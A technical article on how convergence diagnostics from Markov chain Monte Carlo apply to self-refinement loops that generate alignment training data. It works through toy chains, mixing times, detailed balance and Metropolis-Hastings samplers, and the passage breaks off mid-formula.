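# Convergence Diagnostics for Self-Refinement Used to Generate Alignment Data

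## Refinement as a Markov chain, and three meanings of convergence

In self-refinement, a language model drafts an answer, criticises it, rewrites it in response to the criticism, and then repeats the process on the rewrite. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described this loop and ran it for up to four rounds on tasks ranging from dialogue to computer code, using the same model to write, criticise and revise. Developers also use the loop to make training data for alignment, which means bringing a model's behaviour into line with what its developers intend. They train a model on the rewritten answers so that it gives such answers directly, without the intermediate drafts. This training step is called distillation, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used it to train an assistant from a short list of written principles.

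Suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking at night. The model's draft suggests hiding a sedative in the dog's food. When prompted for a critique, the model writes that this could kill the dog and is probably illegal. Its revision recommends talking to the neighbour, keeping a log of the noise and, if that doesn't work, calling the local council. In a second critique, the model writes that the revision is a little cold, and the next version opens with a reminder that animals deserve patience. The developer adds the user's question and that last version to the training set as a pair.

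The developer has to stop refining at some point. Another round, or a different first draft, might have produced a different stored answer, and a model trained on many such answers learns the effects of the stopping point and the first drafts as well as those of the principles. The same problem arises in Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a complicated probability distribution by running a random process for a long time. Statisticians use tests called convergence diagnostics to check whether a run has lasted long enough. Applying these tests to refinement first requires describing it as the same kind of random process.

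### A chain of texts

When a model repeatedly rewrites its answer to one fixed prompt, the resulting sequence of texts is a refinement chain, and the current text is the chain's state. The kernel gives, for each current text x, the probability P(x, y) that the next text will be y. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated paraphrase and translation, and defines the kernel by the model, the prompt template and the decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. Changing any of these three produces a different chain, which may have different long-run behavior.

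The sequence is a Markov chain if the probabilities for the next text depend only on the current text. Including a critique in each round doesn't break this property. If the model writes a new critique c of the current text x with probability F(c | x), and then a revision y with probability R(y | x, c), summing over all possible critiques gives the kernel P(x, y) = Σ_c F(c | x) R(y | x, c).

Let μ_0 be the distribution of first drafts. After one round, the probability of a text y is μ_1(y) = Σ_x μ_0(x) P(x, y), or μ_1 = μ_0 P in matrix form. After K rounds, the distribution is μ_K = μ_0 P^K. A pipeline that runs a fixed number K of rounds and keeps the last text trains on samples from μ_K.

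*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) also uses a Markov chain, but each step adds one token (a word or part of one) within a single generation. Its theorem that this chain has a unique stationary distribution therefore does not carry over to rounds of rewriting.

### Two states, worked through

We can't write out a kernel over all possible texts, so we use a toy model that tracks only whether an answer is objectionable or acceptable. In this model, 90% of first drafts are objectionable. Each round makes an objectionable answer acceptable with probability 0.6 and an acceptable answer objectionable with probability 0.1.

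Of those 90%, four in ten stay objectionable after one round, which makes 0.36. A tenth of the acceptable 10% go bad, which adds 0.01. The new share is 0.37. In general, if b_t is the objectionable share after t rounds,

b_(t+1) = 0.4 b_t + 0.1 (1 − b_t) = 0.1 + 0.3 b_t.

The share stops changing when b = 0.1 + 0.3b, which gives b = 1/7, or about 0.143. Subtracting 1/7 from both sides of the recursion gives b_(t+1) − 1/7 = 0.3 (b_t − 1/7), so each round reduces the gap between the share and 1/7 to 30% of its previous size.

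With a repair probability r and a spoiling probability s, the share of objectionable answers converges to s/(r + s), and each round multiplies its distance from that limit by 1 − r − s. The limit depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the speed of convergence depends only on their sum. Halving both leaves the limit at 0.143 but raises the factor from 0.3 to 0.65, which slows convergence. The starting share affects neither the limit nor the factor. If only 5% of first drafts were objectionable, the original kernel would raise that share to 11.5% after one round and 13.5% after two.

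Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, apply this algebra to rounds of checking and correcting solutions to competition mathematics problems, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the two states. They conclude that most answers will eventually be correct if improvement is even slightly more likely than degradation. This holds in the limit, but convergence can be slow. With r = 0.02 and s = 0.01, the share of correct answers approaches two thirds, and each round closes 3% of the remaining gap to that limit. In their experiments, an eight-billion-parameter model solved one hard problem only after 80 rounds.

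Real answers have more than one feature, and these can converge at different rates. Tone, for example, may converge slowly. Suppose 10% of first drafts lecture the user, and each round adds a lecture to a plain answer with probability 0.04 and removes one with probability 0.01. The share of answers that lecture then converges to 80%, but the gap to that limit shrinks by only 5% per round.

| Round | Objectionable share | Part of first gap left | Lecturing share | Part of first gap left |
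|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 100% | 0.100 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.370 | 30% | 0.135 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.211 | 9% | 0.168 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.163 | 2.7% | 0.200 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.8% | 0.230 | 81% |
| Limit | 0.143 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |

A developer who tracks only objectionable content would stop after four rounds, when less than 1% of that gap remains. At that point 81% of the gap in tone remains, and bringing it below 1% would take 90 rounds. Stopping early happens to help in this invented case, since more rounds would move the assistant toward lecturing in four answers out of five, which few developers want. But the 23% of answers that lecture in the training set matches neither the drafting model's rate nor the refinement rule's long-run rate, because it depends on stopping after four rounds.

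### Equilibrium, distance and mixing time

Each limit in the table is a stationary distribution, a distribution π over texts that one more round of refinement leaves unchanged (π = πP). Individual texts may still change. In the two-state example at equilibrium, 0.143 × 0.6 = 0.086 of all answers improve each round and 0.857 × 0.1 = 0.086 deteriorate, so about 17% of answers change state every round while the proportion in each state stays constant.

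The usual measure of how far a chain is from equilibrium is total variation distance, the largest difference in any yes-or-no property's probability under two distributions of texts: ‖μ − ν‖ = max_A |μ(A) − ν(A)|, where A runs over all sets of texts. The gap in any single property is therefore a lower bound on the distance. After four rounds, the objectionable share is within 0.006 of its limit but the lecturing share is off by 0.57, so the distribution of answers is at least 0.57 from equilibrium, out of a maximum of 1. However many properties have settled, another may still be far from its limit, so checking a list of them cannot prove that the chain has converged.

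A chain mixes as its distribution loses its dependence on the starting text and approaches a single stationary distribution π. The mixing time is the number of rounds needed to come within a stated distance ε of π from any start, or t(ε) = min{t : max_x ‖P^t(x, ·) − π‖ ≤ ε}. At ε = 0.01, the mixing time is 4 rounds for objectionable content taken alone and 86 for tone taken alone. A short run is a chain stopped after a fixed number of rounds that is small compared with its mixing time. Decoding settings can greatly change the mixing time. Zekri and colleagues found that a toy model with a context of three tokens reached equilibrium in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but did not reach it in a million steps at temperature 0.2. These steps are tokens rather than rounds of refinement.

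Statisticians often discard the early part of a run, called the burn-in, because it still depends on the starting point. Roy (2019), in *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, describes a rigorous version that discards everything before the distribution comes within 0.01 of the target in total variation. A refinement pipeline that keeps only the last text treats all earlier rounds as burn-in, even if no one has checked that there were enough of them.

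### Ways to miss the limit

A chain can have a stationary distribution and still fail to approach it. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2004) gives an example with three states. States 1 and 2 lead to each other at random, while state 3 leads only to itself, so a chain that starts at 1 never reaches 3. This chain is not irreducible. In an irreducible chain, every state can eventually lead to every other, that is, for all x and y there is some t with P^t(x, y) > 0. The counterpart in refinement would be a prompt on which refusals stay refusals and helpful answers stay helpful, however many rounds the model runs. The share of refusals in the training set would then equal the share among the first drafts.

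Their other example cycles from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The chain visits every state equally often, but its state after K rounds always depends on the starting state and K, a property called periodicity. Formally, the period of a state x is the greatest common divisor of the numbers t with P^t(x, x) > 0, and a chain is aperiodic if every period is 1. Language models can cycle too. Geng and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, a small Qwen model repeatedly asked to rephrase "We begin with a prologue" alternated between "We start with a prologue" and the original sentence. The final output therefore depends on whether the number of rounds is even or odd.

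A chain with finitely many states that is both irreducible and aperiodic converges to a unique stationary distribution from every start, but the theorem does not specify that distribution. In MCMC, the statistician picks the target distribution π first and then builds a kernel to fit it, usually by using detailed balance. This condition requires that at equilibrium the flow from x to y equal the flow from y to x, or π(x) P(x, y) = π(y) P(y, x), and any π that satisfies it is stationary. The two flows of 0.086 in the worked example satisfy it, as the flows of any two-state chain at equilibrium must. The circular chain violates it but still has a stationary distribution, so detailed balance is useful for building a kernel but not required for stationarity. In refinement, the developer writes a prompt without first choosing a target distribution. The prompt and the model determine the kernel,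 which in turn determines the equilibrium.

### Has it converged?

People who say that a refinement chain "has converged" may mean any of three things:

- the text has stopped changing;
- the distribution of texts no longer depends on the first draft;
- the distribution it approaches is the intended one.

In a single chain, we can observe only whether the text stops changing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define convergence this way in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*. They had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts of machine learning papers for ten rounds each, and counted a chain as approximately converged once two successive rounds each changed less than 2% of the text by edit distance and changed the word count by less than 3%. All 50 chains met this criterion. They also counted exact fixed points, which are texts that the refining model returns unchanged. A text x is a true fixed point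 only if P(x, x) = 1, so one unchanged round is weak evidence when sampling is random. At the default temperature, 94% of the chains returned a text unchanged in at least one round, but only 56% did so in the last round.

Stillness and forgetting can each occur without the other. A model that returned every text unchanged would immediately pass any test of edit distance, but its output would depend completely on the first draft. In the two-state chain at equilibrium, answers no longer depend on the first drafts, although 17% of them switch sides each round. Tone in the worked example is more misleading. Fewer than 4% of answers change tone in the first round, which looks like stability but only means that tone changes slowly.

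Testing whether the first draft still matters requires starting several chains from different drafts of an answer to the same prompt and comparing them after K rounds. MCMC users do this with R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Wu and colleagues ran no such comparison, so their result leaves open whether two different abstracts of the same paper would have ended up alike. Even this comparison can't give certainty. Roy shows by example that empirical diagnostics can miss a failure to converge, and chains that all start in the same region can agree with one another without visiting the rest of the distribution.

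Agreement between chains does not show that they have reached the intended target, which is the distribution over answers described by the developer's principles or by a reward that stands in for them. If the principles allow at most 1% objectionable answers, the two-state chain fails, because 14.3% of its answers are objectionable at equilibrium, and more rounds will not help. The developer would have to change the kernel, for instance by cutting the spoiling probability from 0.1 to 0.006. Detecting this failure takes a measurement from outside the chain, such as human ratings or a check against known answers.

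### Dependence on the prompt and dependence on the draft

The model sees the prompt at every round, so forgetting does not mean losing track of the question. The prompt is part of the kernel, not the state, so each prompt q has its own kernel P_q and, if the chain is well behaved, its own stationary distribution π_q. Advice about a barking dog should still be about a barking dog after a thousand rounds. A test for mixing has to compare chains within one prompt, because chains on different prompts should differ.

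The draft, by contrast, comes from the model whose behaviour the developer is trying to correct, and which draft the model produces is partly a matter of chance. If the final answer still depends on the draft, the old model's faults enter the new model's training data. But sometimes the result should depend on the starting text. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 only the paper's title and the current version of the abstract, with an instruction to preserve every claim and number. All the content was in the starting text, so a chain whose output stopped depending on that text would have ruined the abstract. Similarly, a draft may contain a correct fact or an unusual approach that the model would rarely produce again from the prompt alone. A developer who uses refinement for editing therefore wants the wording to settle and the substance to persist. For alignment data on a fixed prompt, the features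 that the principles govern should not depend on the draft.

### When the current text is not the whole state

The Markov property holds in the experiments of Geng and colleagues because each round is a separate call to the model that contains only the template and the latest text. Many refinement loops do not meet this condition. Madaan and colleagues first write their refinement step as a function of the latest draft and its feedback, but the version they ran puts all earlier drafts and feedback into the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The next draft then depends on the history as well as the current text. Taking the entire transcript as the state restores the Markov property, but the transcript grows every round, so the chain never returns to an earlier state and has no stationary distribution. The latest draft may still settle down in practice, but the standard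 theorem does not guarantee it.

Stopping rules also make the process depend on its history. In *Self-Refine*, the feedback can end the loop. If the critic approves the first draft, that draft becomes the output unchanged, so the rule preserves dependence on the draft by design. Liu and colleagues analyse a stricter scheme that accepts a solution after five consecutive passes and gives up after ten consecutive failures. The state therefore has to include a counter for these runs.

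The two-state model has a subtler problem, because a label or score computed from the texts may not form a Markov chain even when the texts do. Suppose five eighths of the objectionable drafts have blatant faults, which a round repairs with probability 0.9, and the rest have subtle ones, which it repairs with probability 0.1. The average repair rate in the first round is 0.6, as before. Most of the drafts left unrepaired have subtle faults, so the rate drops to 0.225 in the second round. Extrapolating from the first round would therefore greatly overestimate later repairs. Liu and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that the next solution's correctness depends only on whether the current one is correct.

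If the developer changes the instructions from round to round in a set order, the kernel varies with the round, and the state must include the position in the schedule. Bai and colleagues instead drew one of 16 principles at random, independently, at each revision, so every round has the same kernel, the average P = (1/16) Σ_i P_i, where P_i is the kernel under principle i. Roberts and Rosenthal describe this construction for the random-scan Gibbs sampler, an MCMC method that updates one randomly chosen coordinate at a time. In their case every P_i has the target as a stationary distribution, so the average does too. The kernels for different principles need not share a stationary distribution, and the equilibrium of an averaged kernel is in general not the average of the separate equilibria.

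With the same principles and the same odds of drawing each one, the limit still depends on whether the developer redraws the principle every round. Suppose there are two principles, drawn with equal probability. The first has the probabilities used earlier, 0.6 for repair and 0.1 for spoiling, which give a limit of 14.3% objectionable. The second has a probability of 0.1 for each, which gives a limit of 50%. If the developer draws a principle every round, the average probabilities are 0.35 for repair and 0.1 for spoiling, and the limit is 22.2%. If the developer draws one principle per prompt and keeps it for all rounds, half the chains have a limit of 14.3% and half have a limit of 50%, so the overall limit is 32.1%.

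## Theory: when a refinement chain has one equilibrium, and which one

A prompt such as "point out anything harmful, then rewrite the answer" describes a single round. The distribution after many rounds depends on the whole kernel, including the probabilities of changes the prompt doesn't mention. Suppose each round turns a short answer into a long one with probability 0.3 and a long answer into a short one with probability 0.03. At equilibrium, 91% of answers are long, although the developer asked only about harm. If adding "keep it brief" raises the probability of shortening to 0.3, the share of long answers falls to 50%. The developer can't work out either percentage from the prompt alone and has to estimate the kernel or run the chain.

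A refinement chain with a cap on text length always has an equilibrium, because the number of possible texts is finite and every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution. *Rank Centrality* (2012), which uses Markov chains to rank items from pairwise comparisons, notes that this distribution may not be unique if the chain is not irreducible.

### How uniqueness fails

A set of texts is closed if the chain never leaves it after entering. Each closed set has a stationary distribution, and any weighted average of these is also stationary. The first drafts determine the weights the chain settles on. Suppose that, on one prompt, refusals lead only to refusals and full answers only to full answers. Each round, a hedged answer becomes a refusal with probability 0.3 or a full answer with probability 0.5, and otherwise stays hedged. The hedged answers eventually disappear, and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%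 of them end as refusals. If the first drafts are 20% refusals, 40% hedged answers and 40% full answers, the chain settles at 35% refusals. A drafting model that hedged more often would produce a different share under the same refinement prompt, and extra rounds would not remove the difference.

Cycles cause a different failure. A chain that alternates between two texts has only one equilibrium, which gives each text probability 1/2, but the chain never settles into it. The developer can recover the equilibrium by tossing a coin to decide whether to run K or K + 1 rounds.

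A chain whose prompt changes by round may have no single equilibrium. Suppose a developer strictly alternates the two principles from the end of the previous section, whose separate limits are 14.3% and 50% objectionable answers. A round under the stricter principle changes the objectionable share b to 0.1 + 0.3b, and a round under the looser one changes it to 0.1 + 0.8b. The share eventually alternates between 17.1% after the stricter principle and 23.7% after the looser one. Each pair of rounds cuts the first draft's influence to 24% of its previous size, so that influence fades, but the share in the training set still depends on which principle the developer applies last.

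### Unique on paper, out of reach in practice

A model that samples from its full next-token distribution gives every token some probability, so any text within the length cap can follow any other in one round. The refinement chain is therefore irreducible and aperiodic, so it has exactly one equilibrium. This argument fails for greedy decoding, and it can fail for truncation rules such as top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens.

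Even where the argument holds, the chain may approach its unique equilibrium too slowly to matter in practice. Suppose each round turns a refusal into a full answer, or a full answer into a refusal, with probability one in a million. The unique equilibrium is half refusals. Each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − 0.000002, so reducing it to 1% of its starting value takes about 2.3 million rounds. After four rounds, only about one chain in 250,000 has switched, so for a developer who stops there, the two sets of texts are effectively closed. If full answers instead turned into refusals with probability one in a hundred million per round, the equilibrium would be about 1% refusals, but a developer could not tell the two kernels apart with any affordable run.

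A stronger condition guarantees quick convergence. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the next-round distributions from any two current texts, δ = max ‖P(x, ·) − P(x′, ·)‖. Each round multiplies the distance between any two distributions of texts by at most δ, so convergence is quick when δ is well below 1. If δ = 0.5, the distribution from any starting text is within 0.01 of equilibrium after seven rounds, and if δ = 0.9, after 44. A prompt that asks for light edits has a δ very close to 1, because the possible revisions of two different drafts hardly overlap. The guarantee is then no use for whole texts, although particular features, such as the presence of dangerous advice, may still converge fast.

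### Generation as a Markov chain

Zekri and colleagues model token generation as a chain whose state is the text in the context window, which holds at most K tokens from a vocabulary of size T. While the window is filling, each step lengthens the text, so the chain never returns to a shorter one. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest, and the chain stays among the T^K full windows. They prove that the equilibrium is unique and that after n tokens each transition probability lies within (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1) of its limit, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps.

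This bound is too weak to be useful for a real model. The probabilities of reaching the T^K windows sum to 1, so the smallest can be at most T^(−K). With a vocabulary of T = 50,000 tokens and a window of K = 1,000 tokens, T^(−K) is below 10^(−4,698).

Zekri and colleagues also study a different process, in which the model generates text indefinitely. The user's question eventually drops out of the context window, so the equilibrium does not depend on it. A refinement chain keeps the question in the prompt, so it has a separate equilibrium for each question.

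### Resampling one token at a time

Convergence speed is easier to analyse when each step changes only a small part of the text. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain built on models such as BERT, which predict a hidden token from the words on both sides. Each step picks a random position, hides the token there and samples a replacement from the model. Because every token has positive probability, the chain has a unique equilibrium.

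Whether it gets there quickly depends on how strongly the tokens influence one another. For two positions i and j, let c_ij be the largest change, in total variation, that altering the token at j can make to the prediction at i. Let α be the largest sum of these influences on any one position. If α < 1, two copies of the chain can run in step so that the expected number of positions where they differ shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − (1 − α)/n per step, where n is the length of the text. This gives a mixing time of at most

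t(ε) ≤ n/(1 − α) × (log n + log 1/ε),

which grows in order n log n. For 100 tokens, α = 0.94 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 15,400 steps, or 154 replacements per position.

Raising the decoding temperature weakens the influences. Sana and colleagues estimated α for BERT at 1.04 at temperature 10 and 0.94 at temperature 11, so their guarantee starts at about ten times the temperature at which BERT writes coherent text. Mixing may be fast well below that temperature, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

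They also prove a lower bound on the mixing time. It concerns a set of texts, which they call a basin, where every single-token change leading out of the set replaces the model's highest-scoring token with one that scores at least Δ lower. At temperature τ and with a vocabulary of size V, the chance of leaving the basin in one step is at most V e^(−Δ/τ). If the basin holds no more than half of the equilibrium probability, the mixing time to within 1/4 is at least e^(Δ/τ)/(4V). With V = 30,000 and Δ = 20, this bound is about 4,000 steps at temperature 1 and about two trillion at temperature 0.5.

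Using a test related to this condition, Sana and colleagues certify a basin in BERT consisting of 100-token texts with at least 90 exclamation marks. In all 200 texts they sampled at its edge, the next step was expected to add exclamation marks, at temperatures of both 0.5 and 1. They do not show that ordinary prose in BERT meets the condition itself.

Their experiments on natural text broadly fit the theory. On BERT at temperature 1.4, the time for a passage to drift a set distance in meaning from its start grew as n log n. But a chain can drift that far without coming near equilibrium. For a better test, they started two chains from unrelated passages on a similar model, RoBERTa, updated both with linked random choices, and measured how long the chains took to become identical. The chains met quickly at high temperatures but did not meet within 10,000 steps at low ones. The boundary was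 at a temperature of roughly 1.5 to 2 and rose with the length of the text. Some chains on BERT stayed near one topic for thousands of steps before moving on.

One round of refinement can replace every word, so these step counts don't apply to it. Long answers and low temperatures may well slow refinement too, but that is an extrapolation from a different kernel.

The same study shows how a kernel can have an equilibrium that nobody specified. In five masked models, the predictions for each hidden token are not the conditional probabilities of any distribution over whole texts, so the equilibrium comes from the updating process itself. If such a distribution existed, changing two tokens would give the same total log-probability ratio whichever token the chain changed first. Sana and colleagues tested 300 such pairs of changes per model, and in these five models the ratios for the two orders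 differed by 0.64 to 0.80 on average.

### Do language models follow an implicit energy?

If a kernel satisfies detailed balance, its transitions reveal its equilibrium directly. Define the energy of a text as V(x) = −log π(x), so that a lower energy means a higher probability. Rearranging the detailed balance equation gives

log [P(x, y)/P(y, x)] = V(x) − V(y).

The difference in energy between x and y can then be measured by counting how often a model moves from x to y and from y to x, even if the chain is far from equilibrium. The equation can also be tested, because the energy differences cancel around any closed loop of texts, so the log ratios must sum to zero.

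Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, ran this test on language models. They gave a model a word whose letters sum to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. A model might go from WIZARDS to BUZZY, for example. In 20,000 generations, GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words. For 140 triplets of words with transitions between every pair, the log ratios around each loop summed to zero within sampling error. The team repeated the analysis on a system in which several models proposed formulas to fit a dataset, and on smaller word and number tasks with a Qwen model.

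They then fitted an energy to each set of transitions and correlated the predicted log ratios with the observed ones. Fitting produces some correlation even from noise, so they calculated a floor for the correlation from transitions with randomly reassigned destinations, and a ceiling from the same amount of simulated data that obeys detailed balance exactly.

| Task | Pairs of states | Correlation | Floor | Ceiling |
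|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, several models | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words summing to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words in S, Qwen2.5 | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random strings, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random strings, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The tasks with meaningful states are closer to their ceilings than to their floors, while the random strings are closer to their floors. Every task falls short of its ceiling, so detailed balance holds only approximately here, and only roughly for the five-letter words. The correlation also leaves out the most one-sided transitions, because it uses only pairs observed in both directions. Song and colleagues checked those transitions separately against the looser requirement that the missing direction be rare enough, and found most of them compatible with it.

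Having an implicit energy does not guarantee that a chain mixes. With GPT-5 Nano, the chain could eventually get from any of 630 of the 645 words to any other of those 630, so nearly all of the chain has one equilibrium. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five valid words in 20,000 generations and got stuck at ATTITUDE, where 3,480 of 3,542 attempts gave an invalid word. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE.

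Low energy does not mean high quality either. The formula-writing system tended to move towards formulas of lower energy, but these did not necessarily fit the data better. The energy describes where the models tend to go, and a developer needs to compare this with the intended target.

The test would need to be adapted for refinement. A chain of paragraphs almost never visits the same text twice, so there would be almost no return trips to count. A developer could group answers into categories, but would need at least three, because the flows between two categories always balance at equilibrium.

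### Choosing the target first

A developer can also start from the other end, by stating a target and building a kernel to fit it. The usual target in alignment is the reward-tilted distribution

π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where p(y) is the probability that a reference model gives answer y to the prompt, r(y) is its reward, β is a positive number called the reward temperature, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, describe this as the distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims for. It gives the best trade-off between a high average reward and staying close to the reference model, with β setting the price of moving away.

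A stated target can still be a poor one, and even a perfect sampler would produce objectionable answers at the target's rate. Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers are objectionable, as in the two-state example, and acceptable answers earn one more unit of reward. At β = 1, the odds of an objectionable answer fall from 9 to 9/e = 3.3, so 77% of answers under the target are still objectionable. At β = 0.2, the share is 5.7%.

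Z is a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm avoids it by adding an accept-or-reject step. From the current text x, a proposal rule q(y | x) suggests a new text y, and the chain moves there with probability a(x, y) or otherwise stays at x. For the target to satisfy detailed balance, the flows in both directions must match:

π*(x) q(y | x) a(x, y) = π*(y) q(x | y) a(y, x).

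The chain moves most often if the direction with the smaller unfiltered flow is always accepted and the other is cut down to match it. That gives

a(x, y) = min{1, [π*(y) q(x | y)] / [π*(x) q(y | x)]}.

Z appears above and below the line and cancels. Substituting the reward-tilted target turns the ratio into

exp((r(y) − r(x))/β) × [p(y) q(x | y)] / [p(x) q(y | x)].

The right-hand factor cancels if each proposal is a fresh answer from the reference model, since then q(y | x) = p(y) and q(x | y) = p(x). *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) uses this cancellation to choose the random noise from which a generative model starts. Faria and Smith keep the current answer up to a random token and have the reference model rewrite the rest. The factor then reduces to the ratio of lengths |x|/|y|, so the acceptance probability is min{1, exp((r(y)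 − r(x))/β) × |x|/|y|}.

Suppose the current answer has 120 tokens and a reward of 2.0, the proposal has 100 tokens and a reward of 1.5, and β = 0.5. The reward factor is exp(−1) = 0.368 and the length factor is 1.2, so the chain accepts the proposal with probability 0.44, even though its reward is lower. Because the chain sometimes accepts lower-reward answers, it samples from the target distribution instead of climbing to the highest reward it can find.

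### The reverse proposal

This cancellation doesn't happen with refinement prompts. Suppose the same two answers are a rough draft x and a polished rewrite y. The reference model assigns y a probability e^10 times that of x. The refining model turns x into y with probability e^(−40), but turns y back into exactly x with probability e^(−55), because it rarely makes a text rougher. The extra factor is then e^(10 − 15) = e^(−5), and the acceptance probability falls from 0.37 to 0.0025. A developer who looked only at the rewards would accept this proposal about 150 times too often for the stated target.

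A hidden critique makes the correction even harder. The proposal probability is then the sum from the previous section, Σ_c F(c | x) R(y | x, c), and the pipeline has sampled only one of the critiques in it. The reverse probability is the chance that the model, given the polished answer y, would write some critique and then use it to reproduce the old draft x word for word. Sampling a few critiques of y and averaging gives an unbiased estimate, but nearly all of the total comes from rare critiques, so the estimate will usually be far too low. Private reasoning before a rewrite causes the same problem.

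The developer can avoid the sum without approximation by holding the critique fixed and balancing the flows for each critique separately, which replaces the proposal ratio with [F(c | y) R(x | y, c)] / [F(c | x) R(y | x, c)]. If the flows balance for every c, they also balance in total. But the ratio now contains F(c | y), the chance of writing the same criticism of the improved answer. In the barking dog example, that is the chance of objecting to a sedative in an answer that no longer mentions one. Because this chance is small, the rule rejects the repairs that refinement is meant to make unless the gain in reward is enormous.

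In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) have a language model rewrite training problems to make them more challenging for the model being trained, and use a Metropolis rule to decide whether to accept each rewrite. They write out the correction for the reverse proposal, but call it intractable and leave it out. Training on the resulting problems took 52% to 61% less time than with a method that trains a separate problem-setter, at competitive accuracy. But they state that running the chain for longer would not bring it to the stated target.

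If the rewrites in such a chain satisfy detailed balance for some distribution ρ, accepting on reward alone leads to an equilibrium proportional to ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), with ρ in place of the reference model. In the two-state example, 14.3% of answers under ρ are objectionable. A reward difference of one unit at β = 1 lowers that to 5.8%, while the target tilted from the reference model has 77%. Dropping the correction helps here because this refinement kernel tends to produce acceptable answers. With a kernel that tends to add flattery or padding, the same omission would carry that bias into the equilibrium.

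### Samplers that use the accept step

Several recent language-model samplers apply the full rule, all using proposals whose probabilities can be calculated. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses the target p(y)^α with α > 1, which favours texts to which the model already assigns high probability. This is a reward-tilted target in which the reward is the model's own log probability and β = 1/(α − 1). The sampler builds an answer in blocks and, after each block, repeatedly resamples from a random position onwards. Without any training, it nearly matched a model trained with reinforcement learning when tested on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, and it did better than that model on coding problems.

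*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) later tested the method with less favourable results, using α = 4 and ten steps per block on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8% on the 30 problems from 2025 but stayed at 10.0% on 90 earlier ones. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition doubled to 13%. Repetitive text can have a very high probability under a language model, so part of this damage may come from the target itself. The sampler may also not have reached its target in only ten steps per block, and the accuracy figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

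Karan and Du warn that mixing times can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, attribute the problem to the choice of where to cut. If a proof commits to induction at token 20 of 1,000, a uniformly random cut reaches back that far only 2% of the time, and the other proposals reword the same proof. Zhou and colleagues instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, and adjust the acceptance rule for the changed probability of each cut. In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the mixing time then grows with the number of decisions, while with uniform cuts it can grow with the number of tokens. Their sampler was more accurate than the uniform version on several benchmarks. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, make the same diagnosis and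 also concentrate their proposals at uncertain points. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain with many partial answers sampled in parallel and reweighted as they grow. It was 7 to 40 times faster than the Metropolis-Hastings sampler at comparable accuracy.

With a learned reward in the target, Faria and Smith drew 1,024 samples per question from an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Their average accuracy over five benchmarks was 67.1%, compared with 62.3% for a majority vote over ordinary samples and 53.5% for keeping the answer with the highest reward. They set β so that the chain accepted about half of all proposals, and took this as a sign of good mixing. But a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of good mixing, because a chain can keep accepting rewordings near the end of an answer without changing its approach. Their score also comes from combining all the samples in a chain, whereas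 a refinement pipeline usually keeps only the last.

*Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) describes the method most similar to refinement for training data. The model to be trained restates an expert's solution in its own words, with the expert's version in view. An accept-or-reject step steers the rewrites towards the model's own distribution restricted to answers that keep the expert's content. The paper proves that the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model's distribution, a measure of how unnatural the data are for the model, never rises from one step to the next. The proof relies on the general fact that applying the same kernel to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. Any chain with a stationary distribution therefore never moves further from it by this measure, but the proof gives no rate of convergence.

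In Karan and colleagues' chemistry experiment, a Qwen model scored 34.3% before training, 61.8% after training on the expert solutions, 61.3% after training on a single rewrite of each, and 66.0% after training on texts refined with ten steps per block. On medical questions, the ten steps added almost nothing to the single rewrite (45.8% against 45.7%). In chemistry, the divergence was still falling at the tenth step, so the chain had not reached its equilibrium. The short run improved the training data, but the K-step distribution they trained on was not their stated target.

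### A chain built from comparisons

All these targets need a score for each single answer. Human feedback often comes as comparisons, and comparisons can form a cycle that no score reproduces. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose a kernel that uses comparisons directly, which they call Markov Chain from Human Feedback. Let U(x, y) be large when people prefer y to x, and let μ be the reference model's distribution. The kernel is

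P(x, y) = μ(y) exp(U(x, y)) / Z(x),

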